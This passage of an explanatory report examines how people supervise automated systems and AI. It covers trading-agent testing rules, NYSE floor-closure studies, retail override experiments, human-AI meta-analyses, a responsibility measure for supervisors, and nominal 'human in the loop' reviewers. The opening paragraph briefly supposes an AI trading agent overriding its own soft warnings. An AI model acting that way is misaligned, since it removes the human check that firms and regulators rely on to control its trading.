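Testing requirements are harder to apply to such agents. UK rules, which the FCA last updated in October 2025, require a firm to have clear methods for testing an algorithm before deploying it or substantially changing it. If an agent is built on another company's model, the supplier may change the model, or a trader may reword the agent's instructions, without anyone installing new code at the firm. Either change could alter the agent's trading more than a routine software update would. Firms would also be unwise to let an agent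 override its own soft warnings, because the warnings would then add no human check. The firm should make those limits hard or require a person to approve the order.

### What human traders added in New York

Trading firms employ people mainly to supervise machines, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also has brokers on its floor who trade for clients. The exchange closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025) used the closure in *Does Floor Trading Matter?* to measure what the people on the floor had contributed.

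Markets were in turmoil that month, so simply comparing trading before and after the closure would have been misleading. Ringgenberg and colleagues instead compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. If pricing errors rose by 30 points on the NYSE and 26 on Nasdaq, for example, they would attribute only the four-point difference to the closure. They found that the closure widened the gap between buying and selling prices. Pricing errors rose by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

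The method can't rule out that the pandemic affected the companies listed on the two exchanges differently. The floor's partial reopenings help address this problem because they came at different times and under different conditions. Ringgenberg and colleagues concluded from the reopenings that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Dominik Roesch, one of the three, added that clients can give a broker some freedom in how to trade for them.

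During the closure, floor brokers could not trade, but the exchange's market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, kept working remotely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The closure therefore did not remove people from the market. Its results concern floor brokers and face-to-face contact, and provide little evidence on whether people should supervise algorithms.

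The same closure seems to have improved the auction that sets each share's closing price. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, explain that most investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change theirs until ten seconds before the 4 p.m. close. With the floor open, the auction volume announced at 3:55 was 56% of the final volume. During the closure it was 84%, and the announced price was closer to the final one. Both changes disappeared when the floor reopened in May.

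Part of this improvement is almost automatic, since early announcements are bound to be more accurate when nobody can add late orders. But the published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also reports that price changes in the closing auction are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which suggests that late orders make the closing prices themselves less accurate. The NYSE reported the opposite, that its auctions improved when the brokers returned. It has a financial interest in the matter, as Hu and Murphy estimate that fees on the brokers' late orders earned it an extra $52–101 million in 2018. Roesch also thought auctions had become worse without the floor, so the disagreement isn't only between researchers and the exchange.

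There is stronger evidence that floor brokers help during the trading day than at the close. Brokers may know things that are not in the order data, but their privileges at the close also leave other investors with less information.

### Reordering goods in shops

In a shop, stock means goods, and software can decide which products each store should carry and how many to order. A wrong decision might leave an unwanted brake disc on a shelf for months, but the loss is small and a person has plenty of time to correct it. Because the stakes are low, a retailer can also experiment by following the software in some stores and the staff in others, which would be too dangerous with mines or aircraft.

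Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) reported an experiment at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The retailer used software that recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores. Its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could override the software and keep a product on sale. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, a random 15% of the stores followed the software regardless of the merchant's opinion, and the other 85% followed the merchant. The researchers then compared the two groups' profits after deducting the cost of holding unsold goods.

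The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered profits on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits are about to need repairs. For an old part, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

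The evidence is stronger for the difference between growing and older products than for the average loss from overrides. In most of the researchers' additional checks, the difference was significant at the 1% level, but the average loss only at the 10% level. In one of these analyses, an override on a growing product gained roughly three to four times as much as an override on an older product lost. The overall result was negative because growing products were a small part of the range. The retailer would therefore do better to let merchants override the software only on growing products than to allow or forbid all overrides.

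In a later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025) let merchants at a spare parts chain change the sales forecasts that the software used to make stock decisions. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

A merchant's changes can make a forecast worse even if the merchant knows something useful, because every change also adds some error of its own. If the changes are right on average, then

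change in the variance of forecast errors = variance of the merchant's changes + 2 × covariance of those changes with the software's errors

The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance of the errors falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the first term. In this experiment, Kesavan and colleagues calculated a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065, so the merchants' knowledge outweighed the noise they added, and the variance of the errors fell by about 1,768.

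Most of the gain came from a small share of the products. The study covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products with the highest total margins produced 66% of the gain, and the top fifth produced 97%. In some of the lower-margin groups, the merchants' changes reduced profits. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of those with low margins, almost as many as the 82% for those with high margins, although their changes to the high-margin ones were somewhat larger. If they had reviewed only the top fifth, the chain might have kept nearly all the gain for a fifth of the work. Confirming this would take a new trial, because the researchers identified the profitable groups from the same results.

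The two experiments may have had opposite average results because merchants intervened at different points. In the earlier one, a merchant's override replaced the software's decision entirely. In the later one, the merchant supplied a better estimate of demand, which the software still weighed against the cost of holding stock. But the experiments also covered different products and decisions, and neither directly compared the two kinds of override. A retailer could compare them by randomly assigning some products to each.

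## Rules for deciding who does what

The car parts retailer learned which decisions to leave to its merchants by letting software overrule them in a random share of its stores. A navy or an air traffic authority can rarely experiment like that with real mines or aircraft, so its designers depend more on general rules. Four have had influential supporters:

- Give each task to whichever of the two does it better.
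- Automate information, but leave decisions to people.
- Design the person and the machine as a team.
- Take the person out where the machine does better alone.

These rules can conflict. If a sonar aid classifies objects better than the analyst, a designer who assigns tasks by ability would let the aid classify them, while one who wants people to decide would have the analyst approve every result.

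### Comparing people with machines

The oldest rule comes from Fitts's list of what people and machines each do well. Practitioners still used the list more than any other technique in the late 1990s, although Fitts had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Its defenders treat it as a theory of how designers divide work, not as a procedure for dividing it. As a theory, it is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and captures the main pattern in automation, which is that designers automate a function once machines surpass people at it. In aviation, for instance, machines mostly do the routine measurement and control, while people keep the diagnosis and planning. The defenders add that rival theories, which emphasize cooperation between person and machine, are hard to test and rarely help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function.

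This supports the list better as a description of how designers divide work than as advice. Designers may divide work as the list predicts because that division works best, because it is cheap, or because they learned the list as students. Some abilities have also moved from one side of the list to the other since 1951. Only people could reason inductively then, but computers can now do it through machine learning.

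Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, disputed the assumption behind all such lists that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of the old tasks can't show what the new ones will be.

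Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) state in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that one part can generally replace another without side effects only if the parts don't interact or wear out. In their example from heart surgery, anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to plug in cables, label channels, zero sensors and call up one particular window before each operation, a long set-up that produced what they came to call the "normal" screen. Nobody could have predicted this work by comparing how well people and machines measure blood pressure.

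Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order in 2022 gives some support to both Fitts's list and Dekker and Woods's objection to it. The firm had divided the work much as the list would suggest, with software doing the arithmetic and a trader judging the unusual orders. But this gave the trader a new task, reading hundreds of warnings, and the trader dismissed them without looking at most. Dekker and Woods's objection explains that failure well. Citigroup's remedy, however, was based on a comparison of abilities. Software recognises a basket of shares that is far too large more reliably than a trader does, so it now blocks any basket above $4 billion.

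Comparing abilities is therefore a reasonable place to start, as long as the designer also lists the tasks the machine will create and asks who can do them. The comparison must also account for people's time, which economists would call comparative advantage. For this reason, Allen and Kessel's balance principle assigns even a mediocre sonar detector the job of choosing which images to send over a narrow radio link.

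### Leaving decisions to people

The second rule is that the machine gathers and analyses information but a person chooses the action. The main evidence for it is the trade-off in the 2014 meta-analysis, where people seemed to take over less well once the machine had been choosing for them. The rule also keeps somebody answerable for each decision. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the trade-off, and also question whether levels of automation help people design or operate highly automated systems.

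A more practical difficulty is that handling information often involves deciding. A sonar filter only processes information, but an analyst can't choose to investigate a mine in an image that the filter has discarded. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that automated monitoring provides "curated information". A navy that wants people to make the decisions therefore also has to have them decide what the filter discards.

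The collision avoidance system TCAS is the clearest exception to the rule, because it chooses the manoeuvre and pilots have to follow it. Under the rule, TCAS would only announce "traffic, traffic" and let the pilots choose. But crews who can't judge each other's path in the dark, as at Überlingen, might as well decide at random whether to climb or descend, and two crews doing so would make the same choice half the time. The machine should choose when people have no better information than it does, have only seconds to act and must coordinate with someone they can't consult. The rule works much better for the local managers who receive the FAA's traffic plans, because they have hours to decide and may know about a faulty radio that isn't recorded in the software.

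### Whether people and AI do better together

Letting a person decide with a machine's advice makes sense only if that person uses the advice well. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

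People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means the average combined score was at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is probably because people with better judgment can use the AI's advice as extra evidence and reject what is plainly wrong, while people with weaker judgment often reject correct advice. Combining people and AI also reduced performance in decision tasks, which make up most monitoring work, but worked better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

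*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments mostly used older classifiers, not advanced language models, and that their results varied greatly. In October 2026, the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new meta-analysis limited to generative AI. It includes almost none of the earlier experiments.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
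|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly classifiers | Generative AI |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer technology has not closed the gap. The last figure (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18) is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. It is probably a little too negative, because the researchers had to pick the better partner after seeing the scores, and the higher score is partly luck. If two equally good groups of 50 took a test, the higher-scoring group would on average score about 0.08 standard deviations above its true level.

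AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, so it probably leaves out the newest models.

The most useful finding for monitoring work is that human-AI combinations came closer to the performance of the better partner alone, or surpassed it, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). This fits the experience of the Canadian sonar operators, who switched off an aid because it repeated their own search and helped them so little. The finding doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the improvement, since tasks that are easy to divide may also be the ones where people and AI have different strengths.

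Another way to combine people and automation is to collect their judgments separately and merge them, so that nobody has to decide when to trust the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. A navy could do the same with sonar images if it had time to collect several opinions on each.

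### Designing a team

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of who does what. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) answered that people must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next (observability), and to redirect it easily when they see a need (directability).

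*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people work together. Good team members can predict and influence one another's actions, and they keep checking that they understand events in the same way. At an army exercise, for example, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on a shared display and called a staff officer to make sure the officer had noticed it, because the display did not show who had looked.

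Automation often lacks this openness. When ice on a wing makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing until it nears its limit. The crew then suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Klein and colleagues doubted that a fixed-threshold alarm would solve this, because such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. They wanted the automation to signal its difficulty as it approached the limit. They also recognised that teamwork takes time and effort to coordinate, and that a machine becomes harder to predict when it adapts to its operator. This unpredictability is a problem for tools that imitate an individual controller's style.

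Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, together with Matthew Johnson and others, developed these ideas into Coactive Design, a design method for robots. Designers start from how a person and a robot depend on each other, and work out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct.

People can discuss a problem with a language model in ordinary language, which makes one part of teamwork easier. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied how much this helps, using data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They worked first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Conversation raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and people working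 with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not simply copying it.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. The advice helped when it was right, but on every question where it was wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. They achieved only 21–38% of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI.

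The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so comparing them can't show that conversation caused the difference. But circles on a sonar display and flashing data blocks on a controller's screen are also one-way advice. A navy could easily test whether analysts do better when they can ask an aid why it marked something. It should probably also test how well each analyst works with the aid, because people who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it but were no better at solving problems alone.

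Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows both the value of the team approach and its limits. Better observability could have prevented the entire loss, since emails identifying the fault began arriving 89 minutes before trading started, but nobody had the job of reading them. Once the market opened, the losses grew too fast for people to discuss what to do, and an automatic block would have worked better.

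### How much a supervisor contributes

A person can have full authority to overrule a machine and still have almost no effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this effect, using autonomous weapons as their example. The measure relies on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. For a yes-or-no outcome where "yes" has probability p,

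H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The person's causal responsibility is then

responsibility = H(final decision, given the machine's verdict) ÷ H(final decision)

The person's responsibility is 0% if knowing the machine's verdict is enough to predict the final decision with certainty, and 100% if knowing it doesn't help at all.

Suppose that half of a set of sonar images contain a mine, as in the Canadian experiment, and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. The machine has a d′ of 3 and is right 93% of the time, so the odds that any one of its classifications is correct are 14 to 1. An analyst with a d′ of 1 sees the same images and makes the final decision. A rational analyst will overrule the machine only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 14 to 1, which happens in about 2 images per 1,000. The uncertainty about the final decision is 1 bit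 before the machine classifies an image. Afterwards it is the entropy of a 0.2% chance, or about 0.02 bits. The analyst's responsibility is therefore about 2%.

The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, assuming that the errors of analyst and machine are independent.

| Analyst's d′ | Machine's d′ | Verdicts overruled per 1,000 | Analyst's responsibility | Machine alone correct | Both together correct |
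|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 279 | 85% | 69% | 86% |
| 2 | 2 | 118 | 52% | 84% | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 20% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Douer and Meyer found a similar pattern when one object in five was a target. The person's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, and was close to 0 when it was more than three times as high. The analyst in the bottom row agrees with the machine nearly every time because that is the best policy, not because of laziness or bias. This leaves the analyst with nothing to contribute.

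A person can have a lot of influence without being useful, though. An analyst who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a responsibility of 100% and get half the images wrong. The measure is also an average over all decisions, so a supervisor who prevents one disaster in 10,000 decisions has very little responsibility by this measure. It also depends on what people want as well as what they know. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the person's responsibility rose from under 10% to 40–50% when the two used very different criteria. This is because a person who fears misses far more than the designers did has good reason to overrule the machine more often.

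The model also leaves out time, so it assigns the person the same responsibility whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone vetoes it. This is right if the supervisor is attentive, but not if they are distracted.

### Taking the supervisor out

The analyst with 2% of the influence may still get all the blame when a ship hits a mine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer say this can be avoided by either letting the machine work alone or limiting the automation so that the person has a real role. They warn that a compromise between the two may leave people in place only to satisfy a regulation.

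Wilson and colleagues describe how regulations can encourage organisations to add human reviewers in name only. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that adds a nominal reviewer could weaken the rights of the people affected without improving any decisions. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for reassuring people with the phrase "human in the loop" when that human has no evident effect. They do not go as far as recommending that organisations remove such reviewers, but they want anyone who hears the phrase to ask what the reviewer can see, when the reviewer can step in, and what evidence there is that stepping in makes a difference.

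The car parts retailer's experiment directly tested the effect of removing merchants' right to override the software. Removing it would have raised profits on average, but lowered them on products whose sales were still growing. Whether a machine does better alone may therefore depend on the kind of case, so a firm or a navy should consider each kind separately.

Better average performance is also not enough when some errors are far more costly than others. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of its decisions. The supervisor catches a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share f of the correct decisions. Leaving aside wages, the supervisor is worth keeping if

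e × c × cost of a machine error > (1 − e) × f × cost of a wrong override

If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a supervisor catches half of its errors, the supervisor prevents about 1 error in every 2,000 decisions. If wrongly overruling the machine is as harmful as a machine error, the supervisor does more harm than good by wrongly overruling more than about 1 in 2,000 correct decisions. If a machine error is 100 times as harmful, the supervisor can wrongly overrule almost 1 in 20 and still do more good than harm. A shop could therefore be right to remove the supervisor from a machine that a navy should keep supervising, even if the machine and the supervisor were equally accurate in both places.

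If nobody supervises individual decisions, someone has to answer for the whole system. In US share trading, a broker's chief executive already does this by certifying its automatic controls. The chief executive has the power to change the system, but certification, like supervision, can be a formality, as it was at Knight Capital.
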